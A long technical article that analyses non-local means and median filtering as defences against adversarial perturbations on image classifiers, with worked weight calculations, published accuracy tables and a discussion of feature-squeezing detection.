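Averaging more patches reduces the independent part of the noise but not the part the patches share. If the noise in different patches has a correlation ρ of 0.25, the filter can remove at most half of the noise's standard deviation σ, however many patches it averages. Correlation also lowers the expected squared distance between matching patches from 2σ² to 2σ²(1 − ρ), so the filter gives more weight to patches with shared noise than to patches whose noise would cancel.

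Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position in the image, which gives some reason to expect adversarial noise to repeat across similar patches. If two pixels had identical surroundings over the whole area that affects the network's response to them, and the later layers treated all positions equally, the loss would have the same gradient at both pixels and FGSM would move them in the same direction. Real networks meet these conditions only loosely, because they respond to large areas and skip positions as they shrink their feature maps. This argument makes it doubtful that the noise in similar patches is independent, but it does not show how strongly the noise is correlated.

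Non-local means can only average pixels from the perturbed image. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) avoids part of this problem with image quilting, which rebuilds the image from a database of patches cut from clean images. For each patch of the adversarial image, the method finds the K nearest patches in the database and picks one at random. The output contains no pixels that the attacker changed, but the perturbation can still affect which patches are nearest.

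### Smooth and rough perturbations

Noise can also be correlated within a patch, as it is when it changes slowly across the image (low-frequency noise). Suppose this noise shifts every pixel in a patch by the same amount, ε, upward in half of the matches and downward in the rest. Two patches shifted in the same direction have a distance of 0, and two shifted in opposite directions have a distance of 4ε², twice the average for independent noise. The filter therefore gives more weight to patches with the same noise, so averaging removes less of it. With 20 matches, low-frequency noise of 2 falls only to 1.0 and low-frequency noise of 4 only to 3.9, compared with 0.4 and 1.3 for independent noise.

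Goossens and colleagues found that non-local means also often performs poorly on ordinary noise when it is correlated, because the correlation distorts the patch distances. Their version corrects the distances using the noise's covariance matrix, a table of how the errors at each pair of positions vary together. An engineer can measure the covariance of a camera's noise in advance, but that of an adversarial perturbation depends on the attack, the network and perhaps the image.

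In practice, some attacks produce smoother perturbations than others. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) compares the frequencies in perturbations from several attacks. Those that change pixels directly produced diffuse, texture-like noise, which is closer to the kind the filter can average away. The paper's own attack changes a generative model's compressed code for the image, which a decoder then turns back into pixels. Its perturbations were smooth, concentrated on the object and aligned with the image's structure, all of which would make them harder to average away.

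An attacker can also restrict the noise to a frequency band from the start. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) limited PGD to low or high frequencies and attacked vision-language models, which take both images and text, with a budget of 8. On 400 samples, the low-frequency attack succeeded 79% of the time and the high-frequency attack 82%. Avoiding high frequencies therefore reduces an attack's success rate only slightly, at least against models of this kind.

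The network also matters. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) uses successful PGD perturbations as probes, reasoning that their frequencies reveal which parts of an image a network relies on. If so, the same filter may have to remove rough noise for one classifier and smooth noise for another. *Frame the adversary* (2026) argues that dividing perturbations into high and low frequencies is too simple, and studies attacks through the mathematical transforms used to describe their perturbations.

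Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, tested directly which frequencies do the damage. They attacked ResNet-152, an image classifier, on photographs from ImageNet. Because they had both the clean and the adversarial images, they could subtract one from the other, delete part of the perturbation and leave the photograph untouched. A wavelet transform split the perturbation into a low-frequency band and three high-frequency bands, for horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. Against PGD with ε = 8, the results were:

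| Part of the perturbation removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Low band only | 2% |
| Any one high band | 0% |
| Low, horizontal and vertical bands together | 70% |

The network classified 79% of clean images correctly. The adversarial noise does damage in several frequency bands, so a filter that removes only the high-frequency part would leave enough noise to fool the network.

These frequency studies do not measure the correlation that matters most to non-local means, which is whether a perturbation takes the same values in patches that look alike. A spectrum shows only how quickly the perturbation varies across an image. *Spatially Correlated Patterns in Adversarial Images* (2020) examines whether the pixels that make an attack succeed lie close together, which is a related question but also concerns position rather than similarity between patches. A defender who has pairs of clean and adversarial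 images can measure the correlation by finding matching patches in the clean image and correlating the perturbation values at their centres. A value near zero would support the cancellation argument for that attack and network.

### A single pixel changed by a lot

L0 attacks break the first premise, that matching patches still look alike. In Xu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the L0 version of the CW attack changed about 2% of the pixels, or about 20 per image, and the largest change in each image averaged about 165 grey levels.

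Changing one pixel by 165 grey levels adds 165²/9, or about 3,000, to the distance between its 3 × 3 patch and every clean one. With h = 4, each clean patch gets a weight of about 10⁻⁸², so the filter averages the pixel only with itself and leaves it unchanged. If only one channel of a colour patch changed, the distance is about 1,000 and the weights are still negligible. Using 7 × 7 patches reduces the distance to 556, but the weight is still only about 10⁻¹⁵. Patches of that size let the filter reduce a spike of 40 grey levels, as the earlier example showed, but this spike is four times as large and adds seventeen times as much to the distance.

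A 3 × 3 median filter discards a single altered pixel, and can handle up to four in its window if the other five pixels have similar values. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that median filters work much better than non-local means against L0 attacks.

The 2011 rule for the target's own weight would remove the spike in principle, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds a weight of 10⁻⁸² to zero. Even with more precise arithmetic, the rule fails if the attacker has put the same spike in the same place in another similar patch. The two patches then match each other, so averaging them preserves the spike.

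### How much of the perturbation has to go

Reducing the noise helps only if the classifier then returns to the correct label, and the reduction needed varies greatly between attacks. DeepFool overshoots the decision boundary by only 2%, so shrinking its perturbation by slightly more than that should be enough to undo it. FGSM does not stop at the boundary. The direction of its perturbation doesn't depend on the budget, so shrinking the perturbation from 8 grey levels to 1 gives the same image as FGSM with ε = 1, apart from any clipping at black or white. Niu and colleagues' undefended network classified only 16% of such images correctly.

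By that measure, a filter that removes most of the noise can still fail. In the earlier case of independent noise with ε = 4 and 20 matches, the target pixel supplies 27% of the total weight, so 1.1 grey levels of its own perturbation remain in the direction the attacker chose. The other matches also contribute noise, but its direction is unrelated to the one the attacker chose for that pixel.

Niu and colleagues also deleted randomly chosen parts of FGSM perturbations. Removing half made almost no difference at ε = 4 or 8, and removing 80% at ε = 8 raised accuracy from 11% to 17%. This roughly fits the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, since a change of 8 in a fifth of the pixels shifts a logit about as much as a change of 1.6 in all of them. Adding Gaussian noise to clean images had no obvious effect on the same network. The direction of the remaining noise therefore matters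 more than its amount, but mean squared error, the usual score for a denoising filter, measures only the amount.

Stalder and colleagues reach a similar conclusion theoretically. They imagine an ideal filter that leaves clean images unchanged and shrinks any deviation from them. Such a filter defeats attacks that succeed only with perturbations close to the maximum allowed size, because it pulls the image back across the decision boundary. It fails where the boundary is very close to the clean image, since even the reduced perturbation crosses it. In the worst case, the region of misclassified images is a thin cylinder pointing at the clean image. A real filter has the further disadvantage of changing clean images.

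### The price of a stronger filter

Large perturbations lower the weights of matching patches, and raising h restores them. Keeping a match's weight at 0.61 when ε rises from 2 to 8 requires raising h from 4 to 16. Averaging with 20 matches then reduces independent noise from 8 to about 1.8.

The same setting also removes real texture of similar contrast, because the filter can't distinguish it from noise. Suppose a clean image of fabric has vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately 8 grey levels above and below the average. Patches shifted by one column differ by 16 at every pixel, so their d² is 256. At h = 4, the shifted patches get practically no weight and the stripes remain. At h = 16, they get a weight of 0.37, and in a 21 × 21 window the stripes shrink from ±8 to about ±4.

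Poor matches also do harm when there are enough of them for their small weights to add up. Suppose that a pixel has 20 true matches in a 21 × 21 window, and that the other 420 patches are 32 grey levels lighter throughout. At h = 16, with noise of 8, each lighter patch has a weight of only 0.011, but together they supply about a quarter of the total weight and raise the pixel by 8 grey levels, an error as large as the noise that the filter removed. Goossens and colleagues identified this bias and proposed a weight function that drops to zero beyond a set distance.

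Frosio and Kautz found a similar trade-off when they varied the number of patches instead of h. Averaging 361 patches removed noise well from skin and walls but blurred fabric and the details of a fresco. Averaging only the 16 nearest patches kept more detail but left more noise.

A classifier trained on ordinary photographs may also lose accuracy on heavily filtered ones, because their smooth surfaces and missing texture are unlike anything in its training set. This can happen even when a person would still recognise the object easily. Training on filtered images reduces this mismatch but cannot restore the lost detail. When Stalder and colleagues used a bilateral filter in both training and testing, accuracy on CIFAR-10 images without adversarial noise still fell from 74.5% to 69.0%.

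## Placing the filter before a classifier

The simplest defence filters every image and passes the result to an existing classifier. Based on the calculations above, non-local means with a small h should work against slight changes spread over a whole image but fail against a few large ones. Results from tests on real classifiers are consistent with this. In the same tests, a small median filter did about as well against the slight changes and far better against the large ones.

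Unless stated otherwise, the attackers in this section do not know about the filter. An adaptive attacker, who does know about it, could still use the same adversarial images, so the accuracies below are upper limits on the defence's accuracy against an adaptive attacker.

### Choosing the settings

A defender can choose and test the settings as follows:

1. Fix the classifier and everything that happens to an image before it, such as cropping and resizing. Resizing also smooths an image, so the unfiltered images need the same resizing as the filtered ones.
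2. Divide the available images into one set for choosing the settings and another for the final test.
3. Filter the clean images in the first set with several combinations of search window, patch and h, and record the clean accuracy for each.
4. Decide how much clean accuracy the application can spare. For each window and patch, keep the largest h that stays within that limit.
5. Attack the unfiltered classifier on the first set, save the results as 8-bit images, and see which of the remaining combinations restores the most labels.
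6. Repeat both measurements on the second set without changing the settings, and do the same for a local filter that costs about as much clean accuracy.

Clean accuracy can't settle the choice by itself, because a filter that does nothing costs nothing.

In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) used 300 ImageNet images to choose the three settings of a different defence, then tested it on other images. The best settings varied by attack, but the researchers used one combination against all the attacks. This is the right approach because a defender doesn't know in advance which attack to expect.

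Given the weight calculations, values of h from about 2 to 16 are worth trying, with 4 suited to perturbations of around 2 grey levels and 16 to perturbations of 8. For small images, the window and patches should also be small. Switching from OpenCV's default sizes to an 11 × 11 window with 3 × 3 patches reduces the share of pixels affected by the border from 96% to 61% in a 32 × 32 image, and from 22% to 10% in a 224 × 224 one.

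A program that accepts the noise level σ can also adapt its filtering to each image. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes estimating each image's noise level with a wavelet-based method, then running scikit-image's filter. The estimator assumes Gaussian noise, so it may count fine texture in a clean image as noise, which leads to heavier filtering. The clean test images need the same estimation step, or the test won't measure any resulting loss of accuracy.

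The filter usually lowers clean accuracy by only a few points, so the drop should be measured precisely. A tester should count both the mistakes the filter causes and those it corrects. If 60 out of 1,000 clean images change from right to wrong and 20 change from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 4 points, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples would give a standard error of about 2 points for a classifier with 70% accuracy.

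A defence can avoid degrading clean images by filtering only suspicious ones. The defence in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) applies BM3D to an image only if a detector flags it, and a small network predicts how strongly to filter. Clean images stay unchanged unless the detector flags them by mistake, but any adversarial image it misses reaches the classifier unfiltered.

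### Non-local means against the median filter

Xu and colleagues made the fullest comparison. They placed filters before a DenseNet with 94.84% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images and before a MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, with 68.36% accuracy on ImageNet. For each attack, they used only the first 100 images that the network had labelled correctly, because some attacks were too slow for a larger sample. The slowest took 979 seconds per image on ImageNet, or about 27 hours for 100 images.

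The next table describes the attacks. Confidence is the network's average probability for its prediction on the adversarial image. L∞ and L2 are averages in grey levels, converted from a scale of 0 to 1. "Next" and "least likely" are the two target classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | Confidence | L∞ | L2 | ImageNet success | Confidence | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85% | 85% | 4.1 | 220 | 99% | 64% | 2.0 | 767 |
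| BIM | 92% | 95% | 2.0 | 94 | 100% | 99.7% | 1.0 | 359 |
| CW L∞, next | 100% | 98% | 3.1 | 114 | 99% | 90% | 1.5 | 335 |
| CW L∞, least likely | 100% | 98% | 3.6 | 134 | 99% | 81% | 2.6 | 487 |
| DeepFool | 98% | 73% | 7.1 | 60 | 89% | 80% | 6.9 | 185 |
| CW L2, next | 100% | 98% | 8.7 | 73 | 90% | 76% | 4.8 | 170 |
| CW L2, least likely | 100% | 97% | 10.7 | 91 | 97% | 76% | 7.9 | 262 |
| CW L0, next | 100% | 98% | 166 | 536 | 100% | 92% | 229 | 1,740 |
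| CW L0, least likely | 100% | 98% | 182 | 645 | 100% | 81% | 235 | 2,316 |
| JSMA, next | 100% | 43% | 228 | 1,263 | – | – | – | – |
| JSMA, least likely | 98% | 40% | 231 | 1,399 | – | – | – | – |

JSMA needed more memory on ImageNet than the test machine had.

Besides the median filter and non-local means, Xu and colleagues tested bit-depth reduction, which rounds each colour channel to fewer levels (32 levels for 5 bits, 16 for 4). These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

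| Attack | No filter | 5-bit | 4-bit | Median 2 × 2 | Non-local means (11-3-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 15 | 17 | 21 | 38 | 27 |
| BIM | 8 | 13 | 29 | 56 | 46 |
| CW L∞, next | 0 | 12 | 69 | 84 | 80 |
| CW L∞, least likely | 0 | 19 | 74 | 86 | 84 |
| DeepFool | 2 | 40 | 72 | 83 | 76 |
| CW L2, next | 0 | 40 | 84 | 87 | 84 |
| CW L2, least likely | 0 | 47 | 84 | 83 | 88 |
| CW L0, next | 0 | 0 | 7 | 88 | 11 |
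| CW L0, least likely | 0 | 0 | 10 | 85 | 11 |
| JSMA, next | 0 | 21 | 23 | 84 | 44 |
| JSMA, least likely | 0 | 17 | 20 | 76 | 32 |
| Average, all attacks | 2.3 | 20.5 | 44.8 | 77.3 | 53.0 |
| Average without L0 attacks | 3.6 | 26.9 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 69.3 |
| Clean images | 94.8 | 94.6 | 93.1 | 89.3 | 91.2 |

And on ImageNet, where they also tried a larger median filter:

| Attack | No filter | 5-bit | 4-bit | Median 2 × 2 | Median 3 × 3 | Non-local means (11-3-4) |
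|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 2 | 5 | 22 | 33 | 10 |
| BIM | 0 | 0 | 4 | 28 | 41 | 25 |
| CW L∞, next | 0 | 33 | 66 | 75 | 73 | 77 |
| CW L∞, least likely | 0 | 60 | 79 | 81 | 76 | 82 |
| DeepFool | 11 | 21 | 44 | 72 | 66 | 57 |
| CW L2, next | 10 | 68 | 84 | 81 | 77 | 87 |
| CW L2, least likely | 3 | 66 | 82 | 84 | 79 | 86 |
| CW L0, next | 0 | 7 | 38 | 85 | 81 | 43 |
| CW L0, least likely | 0 | 18 | 67 | 85 | 79 | 47 |
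| Average, all attacks | 2.8 | 30.6 | 52.1 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 57.1 |
| Average without L0 attacks | 3.6 | 35.7 | 52.0 | 63.3 | 63.6 | 60.6 |
| Clean images | 69.7 | 69.4 | 68.0 | 65.4 | 62.1 | 65.4 |

Most of the median filter's advantage over non-local means comes from the L0 attacks. On CIFAR-10, its average lead is 24 points with those attacks and less than 5 without them. On ImageNet, the lead falls from 11 points to less than 3. The averages without L0 attacks were recalculated from the individual scores.

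On ImageNet, non-local means did slightly better than the median filter against all four CW attacks that limit L∞ or L2, and the two filters had the same clean accuracy. The median filter's remaining lead on ImageNet comes mainly from its results against FGSM and DeepFool. On CIFAR-10, non-local means kept 1.9 points more clean accuracy than the median filter.

A filter lowers accuracy on clean images and helps only with attacked ones, so the better choice depends on how common attacks are. The thresholds below assume that all errors matter equally and that no filter corrects the label of an image the network would have mislabelled anyway. On these CIFAR-10 figures, excluding L0 attacks, non-local means reduces total errors only if more than about 1 image in 18 is adversarial. It makes fewer errors than the median filter as long as adversarial images make up less than about 30% of the total,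 or 8% if the attacks include L0 attacks in the proportions tested. Errors chosen by an attacker usually do more harm than accidental ones, which lowers all these thresholds.

These results cover only one setting of non-local means and one type of local filter. Xu and colleagues used three other settings in their detection experiments but did not report accuracy under attack for them, so their results do not show how accuracy changes with h. They did not test mean, Gaussian or bilateral filters.

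### What 100 images can show

With 100 images, the standard error is 3.7 points for a score of 84% and 5 points for a score of 50%. Most of the differences between the two filters on a single attack are therefore too small to rule out chance, including the five-point lead of non-local means on one of the CW L2 attacks on CIFAR-10. The gap between 11% and 88% on an L0 attack is far too large to be chance.

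The averages without L0 attacks cover seven attacks on the same 100 images, so the results are not independent. If they were, the difference between the filters' averages would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the median filter's lead would be about two standard errors on CIFAR-10 and little more than one on ImageNet.

The real error could be larger or smaller. An image whose label survives one attack may well survive the others, which makes the averages less certain, but testing both filters on the same images makes the difference between them more certain. Calculating the net effect would require the results for each image, not just the published percentages. The safest conclusion is that the filters perform similarly on noise spread over the whole image, with the median filter perhaps slightly ahead.

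The clean scores on CIFAR-10 are more reliable because they cover the whole test set of 10,000 images. Non-local means leads by 1.9 points, which is more than four standard errors. The tie on ImageNet is less certain. All the clean scores there are exact tenths of a per cent, and the unfiltered score differs from the 68.36% the paper gives elsewhere for the network, so the sample was probably 1,000 images, which would give each score a standard error of about 1.5 points.

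A new test needs more images than this. If two filters lead to different results on 20% of the images, the test needs about 320 images for a difference of 5 percentage points to equal two standard errors.

### Why FGSM and BIM are harder to undo

Every filter did badly against FGSM and BIM. Even the 27% for non-local means against FGSM on CIFAR-10 overstates the filter's effect, because the attack had failed on 15 of the 100 images before filtering. If the filter left those 15 labels unchanged, it restored only 12 of the other 85.

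Xu and colleagues suspected that their filters do worse against FGSM and BIM because these attacks make larger perturbations than the newer ones. This is plausible for FGSM, which has the largest L2 of the seven attacks on both datasets, but it doesn't explain the BIM results. On CIFAR-10, BIM's perturbations were smaller in both L2 and L∞ than those of either CW L∞ attack, yet non-local means reached only 46% accuracy against BIM and at least 80% against the other two. On ImageNet, the CW L∞ attack on the least likely class also made larger perturbations than BIM by both measures, but accuracy was 82% against that attack and 25% against BIM.

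Prakash and colleagues' results show the same pattern with a different network and filter. They tested wavelet denoising, which shrinks the small coefficients of a wavelet transform, in front of a ResNet-50. The CW perturbations were larger on average (0.04 by their measure) than those of the iterative attack equivalent to BIM (0.03), but accuracy after denoising was 95% for CW and 31% for the iterative attack. Because these attacks were all untargeted, it is also less likely that Xu and colleagues' results come from using targets for CW but not for BIM.

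A better explanation may be that CW and DeepFool search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, while FGSM and BIM use the whole perturbation budget. Suppose the classifier is linear and a perturbation is k times the size needed to change the label. Removing a fraction 1 − 1/k of it then restores the label. That fraction is a third if k is 1.5, and three quarters if k is 4.

The L0 results on ImageNet give this idea some support. Non-local means restored 43% and 47% of the labels, although it should leave a change of 229 grey levels almost untouched. Rounding to 4 bits can't remove such a change either, yet it restored 38% and 67%. Many of these labels must have been so fragile that disturbing the rest of the image flipped them back.

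Other results don't fit so well. Xu and colleagues had adjusted the attacks to give high confidence, and on CIFAR-10 the classifier was slightly more confident in its wrong labels for CW images than for BIM images. On ImageNet, FGSM produced the lowest confidence of all the attacks but was the hardest to undo. Prakash and colleagues also say their iterative attack stops once it succeeds, which should have made it easy to undo.

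Osadchy, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues (2017), in *No Bot Expects the DeepCAPTCHA!*, found the opposite order. On ImageNet photographs, a 5 × 5 median filter restored the correct label in 61% of cases after FGSM but in only 16% after an attack that minimises L2. They attribute the 61% to their FGSM noise being very small. They stopped the second attack early to save time, so its perturbations may not have been minimal.

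For a given attack, accuracy falls as the perturbation grows. With Prakash and colleagues' full defence, it fell from 80% to 62% when the FGSM perturbation grew from 0.05 to 0.12, but only from 86% to 82% when the DeepFool perturbation grew from 0.02 to 0.08. The overshoot explanation could be tested directly by running BIM on each image with increasing budgets, saving the first version that fools the network and the version at the full budget, and filtering both.

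An average over many attacks depends heavily on which attacks are included. Five of the seven attacks in the averages above search for small perturbations. Against the other two, FGSM and BIM, non-local means averages 37% on CIFAR-10 and 18% on ImageNet, while the 2 × 2 median filter averages 47% and 25%. The 3 × 3 median filter does best on ImageNet, with 37%, but lowers clean accuracy by 7.6 points. Results against PGD with a fixed perturbation budget are likely to be closer to these than to the overall averages.

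### Other filter trials

Osadchy and colleagues used adversarial images to build a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software. In their setting the filter is a weapon for the bot, which wants to remove the noise and recognise the object. They tried seven filters on 1,000 images, and non-local means was one of them:

| Filter | Labels restored |
|---|---|
| Non-local means | 0.3% |
| Wavelet denoising | 0.2% |
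| Laplacian | 0.2% |
| Gaussian | 0.1% |
| Circular mean | 0.1% |
| Mean | 0% |
| Median | 0% |

Non-local means did best, but it restored the label of only three images out of 1,000, against two for the next filters. Osadchy and colleagues had designed the noise to survive filtering by having their program increase it until a 5 × 5 median filter could no longer restore the label. The noise also survived the other six filters. In addition, their non-local means used 7 × 7 patches but only a 5 × 5 search window, so it was hardly non-local, averaging at most 25 neighbouring pixels.

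For ordinary FGSM noise, they report that the median filter beat the mean, Gaussian and Laplacian filters. They say only that it was faster than non-local means and wavelet denoising, so the trial doesn't show which of those three methods was most accurate on this noise.

Prakash and colleagues proposed a defence that swaps some pixels for randomly chosen neighbours and then denoises the image. They compared five denoisers for the last step, but did not include non-local means. Averaged over six attacks, accuracy was 87.5% with wavelet denoising, 85.1% with deconvolution, 84.1% with anisotropic diffusion, 78.1% with the bilateral filter and 77.3% with total variation minimisation. Adaptive attackers later defeated the defence.

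Another of their tables compares published defences by destruction rate (the share of labels restored) and gives non-local means (13-3-4) a rate of 0.226 against FGSM, 0.444 against BIM, 0.548 against DeepFool and 0.936 against CW. These are the same numbers that Xu and colleagues report as detection rates for this filter on ImageNet, so they measure how often a detector flagged an attack rather than how many labels were restored. For the very similar setting 11-3-4, Xu and colleagues report accuracies of 10%, 25%, 57% and 87% against the same four attacks. The mislabelled figures therefore make the filter look about twice as effective against FGSM and BIM as it was.

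More recent trials have mostly used other filters. Stalder and colleagues mainly add Gaussian noise to the image and then apply several bilateral filters, but they also evaluate Gaussian and median filters. *The Neuromorphic Supremacy* (2026) describes a test with a 5 × 5 median filter, a 6 × 6 mean filter and a bilateral filter in front of a convolutional network. These trials can help in choosing a local filter, but they do not show whether a non-local one would do better.

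Other defences train a neural network to remove the noise. *Trans-defense* (2025) uses a transformer that works on both pixels and frequencies. It reports accuracies 2.75 to 5.1 points above the best earlier defences against FGSM, PGD and BIM on small greyscale images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). A learned denoiser can adapt to the noise in its training data, but non-local means needs no training and has only a few parameters to set.

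### Handwritten digits

Xu and colleagues left non-local means out of their MNIST tests because they thought similar patches would be hard to find in the images. Matches are plentiful in the black background that makes up most of a digit image, but the pixels that identify the digit lie along one or two thin strokes.

For images of digits, a simpler defence is to round each pixel to black or white, whichever is nearer. Nearly every pixel is already close to one of the two, so rounding erases any change too small to push a pixel past the midpoint. Xu and colleagues found that rounding gave an average accuracy of 88% against six L∞ and L2 attacks, and 99.3% on clean images. Osadchy and colleagues undid 97.6% of FGSM examples with the same cut-off, and 55.2% with a 5 × 5 median filter.

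Rounding doesn't always do so well. In *Evasion Attacks* (2026), reducing the bit depth of MNIST images raised accuracy under PGD with a budget of 38 grey levels (0.15 on a scale of 0 to 1) from 32% to only 47%. Still, a result for non-local means on MNIST is of little practical interest unless it beats plain rounding. It is also weak evidence of how the filter would perform on colour photographs, where rounding to two levels destroys the image.

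### Training on filtered images

If a filter lowers clean accuracy too much, the classifier can be trained on filtered images. In *Defense against adversarial attacks on deep convolutional neural networks through nonlocal denoising*, Aneja, Aneja and colleagues (2022) instead added filtered copies of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training images to the originals. They made the copies with non-local means, using a 21 × 21 window, 7 × 7 patches and an h of 3, 5 or 15. They call the copies adversarial examples, although they didn't use an attack to make them. They describe filtering only for the training data, so this is a way to train a more robust classifier rather than a filter placed before one.

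They then attacked with FGSM, changing each pixel by up to 77 grey levels (0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1), and measured how far accuracy fell. A pretrained network here means one already trained on ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Fall without copies | Fall with copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pretrained ResNet-18 | 60.6 | 51.3 (h = 15) | 9.3 |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 from scratch | 48.9 | 44.7 (h = 3) | 4.2 |
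| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-50 | 73 | 60 (h = 15) | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 from scratch | 66 | 56 (h = 15) | 10 |

The paper's headline gains of 9.3 and 13 points come from this table, but Aneja and colleagues describe the last row as an improvement of only 4%. The two figures could both be right if the network trained with copies had a clean accuracy 6 points lower, because its accuracy would have less room to fall. Comparing falls in accuracy would then exaggerate the benefit. Robust accuracy would have been a better measure.

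They also conclude that a higher h makes the classifier more robust. On MNIST without pretraining, however, the stronger filter (h = 15) gained only about 1 point, 3.2 points less than h = 3.

The filter probably did not cause the gain at h = 3. Suppose two patches along a pen stroke differ by 30 grey levels at 5 of their 49 pixels. With no noise allowance, the weight between them is 0.00004 at h = 3 and 0.66 at h = 15, so filtering at h = 3 probably left the digits almost unchanged. The training set would then have contained nearly every image twice. Aneja and colleagues kept the number of passes through the data at 30, so doubling the number of images also doubled the number of updates to the network. A fair comparison would give the original network the same number of updates and train another network with blurred copies in place of the filtered ones.

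The budget is also nearly ten times the usual 8 grey levels, and FGSM takes only one step. A defender can't predict from these results how well such a network would hold up against PGD at a realistic budget.

Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, used the filter in both training and testing. Their filter imitates light-sensitive cells in the eye. It is a local filter that treats each pixel as a cell exchanging current with its neighbours, which evens out differences between them. Three networks trained with the filter classified 56% to 71% of greyscale CIFAR-10 images correctly under FGSM and 44% to 68% under PGD. With JPEG compression or bit-depth reduction instead, accuracy fell to about 20% and 10%.

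Adding random black and white pixels to the training images raised the networks' scores with the retina filter by about 20 points on average, although one of the three networks hardly changed. It gave little or no benefit with JPEG compression or bit-depth reduction. A defender could try the same with non-local means with little extra computation, since it doesn't require generating adversarial images during training.

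The scores after this training look suspicious, however, because two of the networks did better under PGD (83% and 85%) than under FGSM (76% and 79%). With equal budgets, a many-step attack should do at least as much damage as a single-step attack, so PGD was probably failing to find good perturbations. Yue and colleagues also rewrote their filter so that gradients could pass through it, and the attacks then succeeded.

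## Detecting adversarial images by comparing predictions

Xu and colleagues built a detector, which they call feature squeezing, that rejects an image if filtering changes the classifier's prediction too much. An accepted image keeps the prediction made before filtering, so filtering harms performance on clean images only when the detector wrongly rejects them.

In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), an earlier paper on the method, Xu and colleagues warn that relying on the filtered prediction alone gives attackers new openings. In their example, an attacker exploits the filter that rounds pixels to black or white by setting every pixel just above or just below the midpoint. The image looks plain grey to a person, but rounding turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker wants. A detector would catch this easily, because the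 grey image and the picture get different predictions.

### The score and the threshold

The detector adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities (their L1 distance):

score = Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the probability of class i without the filter and qᵢ is the probability with it. Suppose filtering changes the probabilities from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.10, 0.85, 0.05). The score is 0.80 + 0.80 + 0 = 1.6, which exceeds the ImageNet threshold of 1.2128, so the detector rejects the image. A change from (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) to (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) scores 0.4, so that image passes.

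The score is twice the amount of probability that moves between classes, so it runs from 0 to 2. With a threshold of 1.2128, 61% of the probability has to move before an image is flagged. The label can change without the score reaching this threshold. For example, a change from (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) to (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) gives a new label but a score of only 0.9. Attacks that produce wrong predictions with low confidence, such as DeepFool, can therefore go undetected.

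Different filters suit different attacks, so Xu and colleagues apply several, compare the prediction on each filtered image with the prediction on the original, and use the largest difference as the score. This also raises the scores of clean images, because each one's score comes from whichever filter damages it most. With three filters, the classifier also has to run four times per image.

The defender needs only clean images to set the threshold, scoring a set of them and picking a value that no more than 5% exceed. With 500 clean images, the false-alarm rate on new images will typically differ from 5% by about a percentage point. A false-alarm target of 0.1% would need many thousands of images, because only one clean image in a thousand would lie above the threshold.

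### Detection rates

Xu and colleagues tested the detector on the adversarial images from their filtering experiments, mixed with equal numbers of clean images. They used a random half of each mixture to set the threshold and the other half to measure detection. The attackers did not know about the detector. These are the percentages of successful adversarial images that it caught:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: median 2 × 2 | Non-local means (11-3-4) | Joint | ImageNet: median 2 × 2 | Non-local means (13-3-4) | Joint |
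|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 19 | 17 | 21 | 36 | 23 | 43 |
| BIM | 55 | 53 | 55 | 42 | 44 | 64 |
| CW L∞, next | 98 | 87 | 98 | 96 | 96 | 98 |
| CW L∞, least likely | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepFool | 72 | 68 | 77 | 71 | 55 | 79 |
| CW L2, next | 98 | 94 | 100 | 89 | 94 | 91 |
| CW L2, least likely | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CW L0, next | 98 | 25 | 98 | 98 | 71 | 98 |
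| CW L0, least likely | 100 | 23 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| JSMA, next | 84 | 24 | 84 | – | – | – |
| JSMA, least likely | 88 | 27 | 88 | – | – | – |
| All attacks | 83.6 | 55.1 | 84.5 | 81.6 | 75.1 | 85.9 |
| Threshold | 1.13 | 0.75 | 1.14 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.21 |

Both joint detectors combine 5-bit colour, the 2 × 2 median filter and non-local means. The non-local means setting is 13-3-2 on CIFAR-10 and 11-3-4 on ImageNet. On the clean test images, the false-alarm rate was 4.9% for CIFAR-10 and 8.3% for ImageNet.

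As in the accuracy tests, non-local means does badly against L0 attacks on CIFAR-10, and every filter is weak against FGSM and BIM. When the L0 attacks are excluded, non-local means detects about 74% of the adversarial CIFAR-10 images and the median filter 78%.

The same experiments compared four settings of non-local means. Raising h from 2 to 4 increased detection from about 49% to 55% on CIFAR-10 and from 62% to 75% on ImageNet. Switching between 11 × 11 and 13 × 13 windows changed the results by less than a percentage point. But stronger filtering doesn't always help. A 3 × 3 median filter on CIFAR-10 disturbed clean images so much that its detection threshold rose to 1.94, close to the maximum score of 2, and it caught only 49% of attacks.

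### What non-local means adds to the joint detector

Xu and colleagues published only the best combination for each dataset and no version without non-local means. The individual rates still give some information about its contribution, because they can be converted back into numbers of images.

On CIFAR-10, the joint detector caught 459 of 543 successful adversarial images and the median filter alone caught 454. Non-local means and 5-bit colour together therefore added a net five images, three of them from DeepFool.

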